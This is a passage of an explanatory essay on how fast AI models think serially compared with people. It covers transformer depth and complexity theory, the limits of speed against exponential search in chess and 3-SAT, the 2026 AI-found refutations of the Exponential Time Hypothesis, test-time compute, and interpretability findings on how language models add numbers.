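Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 96-layer model, which needs 96 steps to read a prompt of any length because each layer works on all the tokens at once. A hard question gets no more layers than an easy one, so a model that answers immediately is in much the same position as a person making a snap judgement in 100 neural steps.

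Writing helps the model as it helps a person. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, which carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom and adds another 96 steps to the chain. The model takes 96 steps to read a text of 32,768 tokens but 3,145,728 steps to write one. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, but a digit on paper carries even less, and people can still do long multiplication by writing down one digit at a time.

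These figures also give another estimate of how fast models think. If the brain performs 100 steps in 0.3 seconds, it performs about 330 a second. A 96-layer model writing 54 tokens a second, the standard speed of a leading model in August 2026, performs about 5,200, or 16 times as many. Such a model also writes 16 times as fast as a person speaks. The match is partly luck, because a layer and a neural step are very different, but it suggests that models' speed advantage in serial steps is not much larger than their modest advantage in words.

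Theorists have studied which problems transformers can solve with and without the extra depth. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without written working place them inside TC0. If the model may write a polynomial number of tokens before it answers, one idealised kind of transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proofs, the transformer typically imitates a simple step-by-step computer. Its tokens record the computer's state and memory contents, and it carries out each step by writing more tokens.

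In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues (2024) show that, under their assumptions, a transformer that writes *T* tokens can solve the same problems as a circuit of about *T* gates, where each gate may be a small circuit of constant depth. They also tested models on adding lists of numbers and giving only the remainder after division. Shallow models that had the partial sums only as hints did well on lists of reasonable length, but models that wrote out the partial sums did much better, especially on long lists.

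The limits on a single pass can be less severe than they sound. For example, a model might be given a list of moves that rearrange five cups and have to work out where each cup ends up. Theorists believe that no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do this for lists of every length, so a transformer could not do it in one pass. Writing down the order of the cups after each move makes the task easy. But the moves can also be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, so a million moves need only about 20 rounds. A model with 96 layers therefore has enough depth for any list it is likely to see. It would run out of layers much sooner on Rule 110, where no similar way to combine steps is known.

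All these theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Liu and colleagues tried to extend their theory to training and gave up, because they could neither find nor prove the theorems they needed.

Taking many steps does not always add depth. Diffusion models, used for images as well as text, refine their output over many passes. Liu and colleagues proved that if each pass stays within TC0 and the answer has a fixed size, the model can reliably solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many passes. Because the passes converge on a fixed target, the output is close enough to give the right answer after some constant number of them, and a constant number of shallow passes is still shallow. Consistent with this, the quality of generated images stops improving after about 300 passes, and one diffusion language model predicted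 text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024.

The theorem doesn't cover outputs whose length grows with the size of the problem, so it might not apply to a diffusion model that writes its working in successive blocks. Within a block, though, a diffusion model fills in many tokens in the same pass, so its tokens per second overstate how much serial thinking it does.

### A million people or one fast mind

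Suppose a problem takes a million steps that must be done one after another, and a person needs a minute for each. One person working day and night would finish in just under two years. A million people would take just as long, because they couldn't work on different steps at the same time. A mind a million times faster would finish in a minute.

Speed can replace workers much more easily, because a fast mind can do each person's job in turn if it has enough memory to keep track of them all.

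Most real jobs include some work that can be divided among people and some that must be done in order. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, extra workers can't speed up a job by more than a factor of 1/*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the work that must be done in order. If a project would take one person 100 days, including five days of steps that must follow one another, a million helpers could cut it to just over five days. A mind 1,000 times faster than a person could do the whole project alone in less than two and a half hours, because it would also speed up the steps that can't be divided.

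Long chains of reasoning have also helped language models in experiments. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, who gave models a fixed number of tokens to solve mathematics problems, either in one long chain or in many short ones with a majority vote on the answer. Long chains did consistently better on four sets of problems, from school competitions to olympiads. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, another group found that voting stopped helping after a while, but longer chains kept helping until the model ran out of room for text.

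Voting is a poor use of a crowd, however, because each voter attempts the whole problem without seeing the others' work, while a well-run team would divide it up and pass on partial results. The experiments therefore show that long chains beat crowds that vote, but not how a better-organised crowd would do.

A stronger objection to applying the theory to people is that people have computers. An ordinary laptop can run a million rows of Rule 110 in minutes. When people know the rule for each step, they can give the whole chain to a machine that does not think, and a fast mind has little advantage over them. A fast mind's advantage is in chains where each step takes judgement, such as deciding what to try next in a proof after seeing why the last attempt failed.

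Nobody yet knows how much important work consists of such chains. Liu and colleagues argue that even school mathematics is probably serial, because a word problem can be drawn as a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and evaluating such networks is P-complete in general. But a school problem involves only a handful of calculations, and a problem isn't necessarily hard because it resembles a hard one. Research seems a better candidate, since results often depend on earlier results that took years to find. Some of those years were spent waiting for someone to have the right idea, though, and more people thinking at once might have shortened the wait.

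### Limits of the theory

The classification applies to the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases people care about may be much easier. For example, Rule 110 started from a row of zeros produces only zeros, so anyone can predict its millionth row. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method might handle most cases that arise in practice even when the problem as a whole is inherently serial.

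An approximate answer is also often good enough. Tracking every molecule in a room would require calculating an enormous chain of collisions, but an engineer who wants to know the pressure needs only a short formula. Much of science consists of finding descriptions like this that leave out unimportant steps. Such descriptions are not always available. Liu and colleagues deliberately constructed decision problems in which even an approximately optimal strategy is inherently serial, but nobody knows how common such problems are elsewhere.

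The theory is also of little help with problems that are too hard for P, where the total work grows exponentially and matters more than its order. All of it depends on the belief that TC is smaller than P. If the two were equal, every problem in P would have a fast parallel solution, and none would be inherently serial by this definition. A crowd could then match a fast mind on any of them, although it might need 10^18 members, because the theory only requires the crowd's size to be polynomial.

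### The complexity results of autumn 2026

By the middle of 2026, nobody had come close to proving the belief that TC is smaller than P. In June a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that it would be impressive if AI could show that some problem in NP, a class that includes all of P, was too hard even for polynomial-size TC0 circuits. Proving that TC is smaller than P would mean showing that some problem in P is too hard for much deeper circuits. AI systems then settled several famous questions in the field within a few months, so it is worth checking whether this was one of them.

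In November both Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. It shows that computing the permanent, a quantity derived from a grid of numbers, takes circuits whose size, measured in gates, is more than polynomial. Depth is not the obstacle, because theorists have known since the 1980s how to rebuild any polynomial-size circuit in VP so that its depth grows only as the square of a logarithm.

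On November 24 OpenAI published a proof about the number of operations needed to multiply matrices. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that it also proved a result OpenAI had not announced. Any circuit that checks whether a list of *n* items contains a duplicate needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some positive constant *a*. Earlier lower bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to *n*. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Zamir puts the chance that someone will eventually settle P versus NP at perhaps 5%, up from 1% the day before.

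This bound does not separate TC from P either, because it is only slightly more than linear and a separation would have to rule out every polynomial. Looking for duplicates is also easy to do in parallel. A circuit can compare every pair of items at once, so a million items would take about 500 billion comparisons but only a few layers.

The autumn's refutations may matter more, because they show that experts can be wrong about what computers cannot do. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes how an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. With help from an Anthropic model, researchers also overturned a half-century-old conjecture about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. People believe that TC is smaller than P for similar reasons, mainly because many able people have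 looked for fast parallel methods and failed.

But those refutations came from small improvements. The new method for the three-number problem takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, while experts had expected the minimum to be roughly *n*². To prove that TC equals P, someone would have to find a way to cut chains of a million steps to a few hundred or a few thousand for every problem in P. That would be a far greater surprise than anything AI proved in 2026, so it is still reasonable to assume that inherently serial problems exist.

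## How far speed can replace insight

The number of steps in a computation can be as much of an obstacle as serial depth, which concerns their order. Anyone can attack a hard puzzle without insight by trying possibilities until one works, and any number of helpers can share the work. But the number of possibilities often grows so quickly with the size of the puzzle that no advantage in speed is enough to keep up.

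### What a billionfold speed-up buys

How much a speed-up helps depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Suppose a machine becomes a billion times faster. If the work grows as *n*³, the machine can handle a problem 1,000 times larger in the same time, because 1,000³ is a billion. If each added item doubles the work, so that the work grows as 2^*n*, the machine can handle only about 30 more items, because a billion is about 2^30. The table also gives the gain from a 10,000-fold speed-up, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate for existing hardware.

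| Work grows as | 10,000 times faster | A billion times faster |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 100 times larger | 32,000 times larger |
| *n*³ | 22 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| 2^*n* | 13 more items | 30 more items |
| 35^*n* (chess, every line) | 2.6 more half-moves | 5.8 more half-moves |
| 35^(*n*/2) (chess, ideal pruning) | 5.2 more half-moves | 11.7 more half-moves |

The last two rows assume that a chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that considers every legal move has 35 positions to examine after one half-move (one move by one player), 1,225 after two and about 43,000 after three.

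Pruning saves much of this work without changing the result. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it always happens to try the best moves first, the number of positions falls to roughly the square root of what it was. Looking 12 half-moves ahead then takes about 3.7 billion positions instead of 3.4 × 10^18. At this depth, this one idea helps as much as making the machine about 900 million times faster, and it helps more at greater depths.

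A better method can improve on blind search far more than a billionfold speed-up can. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible trips has about 99,000 digits, and checking them a billion times faster would help only as much as cutting nine digits from that number. Keld Helsgaun found a very good route in March 2003, and in May 2004 researchers finished proving that no route was shorter. Their computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. Speed is very useful once such a method exists, because a machine 10,000 times faster could do the same computation in about three days.

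Someone who only wanted a good route could have stopped much earlier. By June 2003 the researchers had shown that Helsgaun's route, 855,597 units long, was at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible. They then spent almost a year closing that gap, which was less than 0.01 percent of the route's length.

### Speed and judgement in chess

When IBM's Deep Blue played the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second. A common estimate for Kasparov is three. By that estimate, Deep Blue examined about 67 million times as many positions a second, a lead of 26 doublings, yet it won the six-game match by only one point, 3½ to 2½.

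In three minutes, a typical time for one move, Kasparov could have looked at about 540 positions, fewer than the 1,225 that lie just two half-moves ahead. Nearly all of his strength must have come from knowing which positions to look at and how to judge them. Deep Blue's speed made up for its weaker judgement, but its builders had also programmed in a great deal of human chess knowledge.

Deep Blue was a supercomputer, but a participant in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* pointed out that programs on ordinary computers of 1997 could also play as well as the best people if given orders of magnitude more time than the people had. With normal time limits, these programs were rated about 2,400 to 2,500, while Kasparov was rated around 2,800. So a machine can match the best human results while being much slower than a person.

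Chess ratings also show how much speed helps. Chess programmers have long estimated that doubling a program's thinking time adds 50 to 70 points to its rating. A player rated 60 points above an opponent can expect to score about 59% against them. At 60 points per doubling, the ordinary programs of 1997 would have needed 30 to 100 times as long per move to reach Kasparov's rating.

Extra thinking time adds less strength the longer a program already thinks. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson made versions of the chess machine Belle play one another at different search depths. Searching one half-move deeper added roughly 200 rating points in shallow searches and less in the deepest ones. Testers of later programs have seen the same pattern, with extra time changing fewer moves and more games ending in draws. If the gain stayed constant, 30 doublings of thinking time would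 add 1,800 points, about the distance from a weak club player to a world champion, but a program that already plays well would gain far less.

DeepMind's AlphaZero showed how much good judgement can reduce the need for search. In the chess matches that David Silver and colleagues described in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still won more games than it lost when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

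AlphaZero saved less computation than the position counts suggest, because its neural network needed far more arithmetic to judge each position than Stockfish's simpler scoring did. Its judgement also depended on speed. It learned by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, and in the process came upon ideas that surprised grandmasters. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. This fast training let AlphaZero search fewer positions during a game. Learned judgement and fast search also work well together, and Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their program's search in 2020.

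### Language models that think for longer

Language models can also give better answers when they have more time. People can increase a model's test-time compute, the computation it uses to answer one question, by letting it write a longer chain of thought or try the question many times. On many tests, accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the computation doubles, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much added computation as the one before.

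In December 2024, the organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 model on puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Using 172 times as much computation raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%, an average of about 1.6 percentage points for each of the 7.4 doublings in computation. OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs at up to 14 times the standard speed, which allows fewer than four doublings in the same waiting time.

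Longer thinking eventually stops helping. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to end its reasoning. This raised its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 50% to 57%, but the gains then levelled off, and a model made to continue for too long tended to repeat itself. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found tasks on which some models did worse the longer they reasoned, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Running such a model faster would not correct these errors, because it would only reach the same answer sooner.

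If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. When *p* is one in a trillion, even a billion attempts have only a 0.1% chance.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on real programming faults. A model that fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt fixed 56% with 250 attempts at each. If every fault had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The faults evidently varied greatly in difficulty, and the model had almost no chance of fixing many of them. As the number of attempts grows, the additional problems solved are harder ones, which is one reason the success rate rises so slowly.

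Automatic tests showed which attempts had fixed the programming faults. Without such tests, the correct answer has to be identified some other way. When Brown and colleagues used majority votes or a second model to choose, the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

Better training can replace a great deal of thinking time. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that, for systems playing Hex, using ten times more computation in training could reduce the computation needed during play about 15-fold. For language models, the trade-off depends on how hard the question is. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a small model enough extra thinking to match the total computation of a model 14 times larger. The small model could outperform the larger one on questions it already answered correctly some of the time. On the hardest questions, extra training was the better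 use of computation.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists conjectured a limit on how far any method could improve on blind search for a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to find out whether *n* on/off switches can be set to obey every rule on a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches. For example, a rule might be met if switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on.

A set of 100 on-off switches has about 10^30 possible settings. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all, and one a billion times faster would still need 40,000 years.

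People had found much better methods long before 2026. The best ones take about 1.31^*n* steps, leaving out smaller factors, or some 500 billion steps for 100 switches. At a billion steps a second, that is about nine minutes. At this size, the better method is more than 10^18 times faster, a billion times the gain from the billionfold speed-up. But the number of steps still doubles with every two or three extra switches, so a computer a billion times faster could handle only about 77 more in the same time.

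The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that something like this is unavoidable. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps. The 1.31^*n* methods take about 2^(0.39*n*) steps. The hypothesis allowed for a smaller constant, but not for a series of improvements that brought it down to zero.

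Refuting the hypothesis required an algorithm that takes 2^o(*n*) steps, where o(*n*) is an exponent that shrinks toward zero as a fraction of *n* as *n* grows, and so eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted the hypothesis in public, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), but for 27 years nobody found such an algorithm.

### Two refutations in one day

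On October 16, 2026, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found one. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model found its core algorithm without human input. On October 17, OpenAI finished checking its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The companies published their results within hours of each other on October 26.

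Both algorithms take 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, where the O stands for an unstated constant factor in the exponent. The refutation only required finding out whether there are any good settings, but both algorithms count them all, which is at least as hard.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods in elementary terms. The method starts from the fact that a puzzle is much easier if it splits into independent parts. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches in two groups of 50, and no rule involves switches from both groups. A computer can then count the settings that obey the rules in each group separately and multiply the two counts. It has to try 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100, which is over 500 trillion times fewer.

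Hard puzzles don't split, because their rules tie all the switches together. The method therefore builds a family of altered puzzles, one for each value of an adjustable setting, *T*. The puzzle is the original one at *T* = 0 and nearly splits at certain other values, which makes it easy to solve there. A fixed recipe produces a number for each value of *T*, and these numbers lie on a smooth curve that a computer can reconstruct from a few points. The computer calculates those points where the puzzle is easy, then reads the answer to the original puzzle off the curve at *T* = 0.

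Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules.

1. Score each rule 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiply the two scores, then add up the products for all eight settings. The total is the number of good settings, five.
2. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a blend, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. The total then becomes 5 − 2*T*.
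3. At *T* = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings, switch 3 has one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The total follows a straight line with a slope of −2. Going back one unit from a height of 3 gives 5 at *T* = 0, the correct count.

A real puzzle never splits this cleanly. The method lets rules outside a team depend on a few summaries of it, such as how many of its switches are on, and then goes through every combination of summary values. It also needs slopes and higher rates of change, which take a lot of computation because they again involve several teams. The hard part of the proof is limiting the computation for all these steps at once while the teams become an ever smaller fraction of the switches.

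Anthropic's algorithm turns the puzzle into a network of tables and merges them in levels. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reports that each additional level squares the number of tables and reduces the exponent by a constant factor, which is √2 for the pieces used in the construction. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the exponent shrinks only by the square root of a logarithm, which gives the running time its √log *n* term.

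That function grows extremely slowly. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the exponent is proportional to *n*/√log *n*. If the unstated constant were 1, the exponent would be *n* divided by 3.7 for a million switches, and *n* divided by less than 14 for 10^80 switches, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Why nobody will run these algorithms

The constant is much larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 3, OpenAI's general algorithm would be guaranteed to beat an exhaustive search only on puzzles with at least about 10^126 switches. They also trace the actual constants through the proof of OpenAI's sharper method. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, that method guarantees an improvement only when the total number of switches and rules is more than a billion binary digits long. No computer could store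 a puzzle of that size.

Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier methods, which is a harder test. For puzzles with one rule per switch, the algorithm's proved bound is better than theirs only when there are at least about 2^33,858 rules. Majdoddin's improvements lower this threshold to about 2^420, still around 10^126. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm of the same general design, whatever its constants, can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2^6,000 switches.

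Faster hardware would not change the sizes at which the new algorithm overtakes the old ones, because a machine that is a billion times faster speeds up all of them by the same factor. Both companies' papers state that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

In practice, programs for solving 3-SAT often do far better than any of these guarantees, which concern the worst puzzle of each size. Engineers use the programs to check chip designs with enormous numbers of switches. This works because puzzles from real work tend to have a structure that the programs can exploit.

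### What the refutation changed

The main change is in what theorists believe about other problems. They had argued in hundreds of papers that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, some other problem must also be slow to solve. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of these results still hold with a small adjustment.

Their substitute is the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by less than any such power would, so they don't contradict it. Theorists can still use the hypothesis to prove slightly weaker limits. For example, finding a route that visits every point of a flat network once was supposed to need an exponent of about *n*^0.5, and they can still rule out *n*^0.49.

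Some problems did gain faster algorithms, at least in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover, which asks for a small set of points touching every link in a network, among the problems that now have 2^o(*n*) methods. It reports that no such gain is known for several related problems that also require the chosen points to be connected, because encoding that requirement takes too many extra switches.

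A nondeterministic machine is an imaginary computer that always makes the right guess if there is one. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that an ordinary machine can reproduce *t* steps of a nondeterministic machine's work in 2^O(*t* log log *t* / √log *t*) steps, so it can always do better than blind guessing. Whether polynomial time would be enough is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

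Williams told AFP that the result was still theoretical but could lead to much more efficient ways of computing. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. Both can be right, because the first algorithm to improve on a known limit is often far from the best one.

### Fast searchers and better methods

A model that finds a new algorithm is also searching, but through possible methods, and finding a better one can help more than any fixed increase in speed if the problem is large enough. Cutting the number of steps from 2^*n* to 2^(*n*/2) reduces the work by a factor of about a billion at *n* = 60 and about a million billion at *n* = 100. A fast machine that cannot solve a problem by brute force might therefore solve it by first searching for a better method.

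The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is evidence that this can happen, although it is hard to tell how much speed contributed. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of its model, the prompts or the computing power behind the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the model tried many approaches quickly or had unusually good judgement about which to try. However, two companies' models succeeded on the same day, which suggests that the result was more than one lucky guess.

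Methods can improve quickly once somebody has the first one. Majdoddin's paper, which lowered the threshold from 2^33,858 rules to 2^420, is dated October 30, four days after the announcements. Claude models searched for the proofs and drafted the text, while Majdoddin chose the questions and decided what to keep. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was also a simpler refutation by late November.

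Quantum computing offers an example closer to practical use. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits, a separate program checked and scored each design, and Claude tried again. In seven of eight tasks, its designs needed fewer qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and fewer operations than the best published ones. On a combined measure of resources used, the improvements ranged from 4.1 times to more than 9,100 times. In the largest case, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to 2,395.

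These are estimates, since nobody has run the circuits on a quantum computer. The experiment also needed more than speed, much of which is wasted when a search keeps returning to familiar ideas. Left alone, Claude tended to prefer well-known approaches and to doubt its own apparent improvements, so the researchers made it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally prompted it to look more widely.

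People improve methods too, only more slowly. FeMoco is part of an enzyme that bacteria use to capture nitrogen. In 2017, simulating it on a quantum computer was estimated to take about 50 trillion operations. Over eight years, many research groups cut that estimate to about 340 million, a gain of nearly 150,000 times, or 17 doublings. They did this before anyone had a quantum computer that could run the calculation.

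### When the wasteful route wins

Suppose a person with the right idea needs *n* steps to solve a problem, and a machine without it needs *n*² steps. A machine whose steps are 10,000 times faster finishes first as long as *n* is below 10,000, which covers many real problems. If the machine must instead try 2^*n* possibilities, it finishes first only up to *n* = 17. A machine a billion times faster than the person finishes first only up to *n* = 35. Beyond that, the person finishes first, by a margin that nearly doubles each time *n* increases by one.

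Feedback along the way can make the second kind of problem even easier than the first. A padlock with ten dials, each showing ten digits, has ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. Computer programs with separate tests for each part can work like this, and so can proofs that break into lemmas (intermediate results) that a computer can check one by one. A fast machine can make many bad guesses at each stage and still succeed, because it doesn't have to guess every stage correctly at the same time.

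Without such feedback or a better method, the number of possible settings soon exceeds what any hardware could test. If every atom in the observable universe tested a billion settings a second, trying every setting of 400 switches would still take about 10^24 years.

For some tasks, no better method can exist because the answer is too long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. At a billion moves a second, 64 discs take 585 years. A machine a billion times faster would finish them in 18 seconds, but it would need 40,000 years for 100 discs, even though a child can learn the rule for choosing each move.

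## Routes that people would not take

A solution can be long without being strange. Anyone who knows the rule for choosing each move in the Tower of Hanoi understands the whole solution, however many moves it takes.

A solution can be unfamiliar for four reasons. It may be too long to follow. It may represent the problem in a way people do not use. It may have no organising idea, so that there is nothing to understand beyond the individual steps. Or the machine's written account may differ from the computation that produced the answer. Fast hardware explains some of these reasons much better than others.

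### Chess endings of more than 500 moves

When only a few pieces remain in a chess game, a computer can find the correct result of every possible position and store the results in an endgame table. To find White's wins, it works backwards from the end:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
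3. Mark the positions in which White has a move that leads to a marked position.
4. Mark the positions in which every move by Black leads to a marked position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new positions turn up.

Each round adds positions that are one step further from checkmate, so the table also gives the length of every win. The computer finds Black's wins in the same way, and all the remaining positions are draws.

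In chess, a king and queen against a lone king can be arranged in about 40,000 positions, and White needs at most ten moves to force checkmate. With seven pieces on the board there are about 424 trillion positions, and the longest forced win takes 549 moves, compared with about 40 for an ordinary game.

In another seven-piece ending, White has a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight, and needs 517 moves just to force a decisive capture. White's king visits all but 12 of the 64 squares on the way. Black's position becomes hopeless quite suddenly, after move 508. Players usually make sense of a long game by dividing it into stages, such as winning a pawn and then exchanging queens, but here even grandmasters cannot say what most of the moves are for. The play may have no organising idea, or one that takes too many moves to become visible.

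Length seems to be a large part of the difficulty, because people can master much shorter endings. A queen beats a rook in at most 35 moves, though computers defend so well that strong players have failed to win against them. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how Peter Leko, at 14, was sure he could win this ending and failed. He then worked out a winning method in his head overnight and played it flawlessly against the computer the next morning.

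The tables have also proved experts wrong. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops in a certain defensive position. The tables show that the bishops generally win, though it can take them up to 78 moves. Some of these discoveries are useless in real games, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

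Building a table requires great speed but no chess skill beyond knowing the rules. A person who examined one position a second would need about 13 million years for the seven-piece endings. Even computers cannot take the method much further, because each added piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

### Adding numbers on a helix

A machine can also reach an ordinary answer in an unfamiliar way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100.

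A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the lists for whole numbers follow a pattern with only nine components. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, each list has 4,096 entries. One component is the number *n* itself, which places it on a line. The other eight are cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair places *n* on a circle that takes *T* steps to go round once. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring.

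To add two numbers, the models seem to use what researchers call the "Clock" method, in which the angles on each circle add up like the turns of a clock hand. For 67 + 58, the method works like this:

| Part of the helix | 67 | 58 | Total | Clue to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
| Circle of 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, a full turn | It is a multiple of 5 |
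| Circle of 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Circle of 100 | 241.2° | 208.8° | 450°, the same as 90° | It ends in 25 |
| Line | 67 | 58 | 125 | It is about 125 |

Only the line distinguishes 125 from 25. The smaller circles protect against small errors, even though the circle of 100 already gives the last two digits. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100 but 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10.

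GPT-J does all this in one pass through its 28 layers, without writing out intermediate steps. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, bring the two helices together, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer.

A pattern inside a model may have no effect on its output, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models used the helix. Suppose that while a model is working on 21 + 58, the researchers replace its internal list for 21 with the list that the helix formula gives for 67. If the model adds with the helix, it should then give 125, the sum of 67 and 58, a higher score.

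In GPT-J, copying over the complete list for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 units on average. The helix version, which used only nine ingredients, raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A standard method of compressing the list to nine ingredients raised it by 6.13, and a formula made of powers of *n* raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the list damaged the model's addition about as much as removing the whole list. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not have this effect.

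The explanation is incomplete. An obvious way to add angles is to use trigonometric identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model does this calculation. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than standard compression, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of separate rules of thumb, and a model could use both these rules and the helix.

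In 2022 Ziming Liu and colleagues studied very small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do. These models handled new sums correctly when they had arranged the numbers in circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues identified the Clock method in such models in 2023, and others soon found that some of them used another method, called "Pizza". Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that models trained on ordinary text, which nobody had designed to do arithmetic, add in a way similar to the Clock method.

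People can understand this method once someone has described it. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare it to decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two every hundred. It is also not very accurate. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums right, and the best of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, got 98%. The method doesn't depend on speed either, because the same model would use the same helix on a slow chip. The helix therefore supports the claim that machines need not think as people do, but not the claim that their methods lead to answers people would miss.

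### Proofs with nothing to grasp

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that you can colour every whole number from 1 to 7,824 either red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

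A single successful colouring proves the first half. Proving the second half requires ruling out every colouring of 7,825 numbers, and the number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits.

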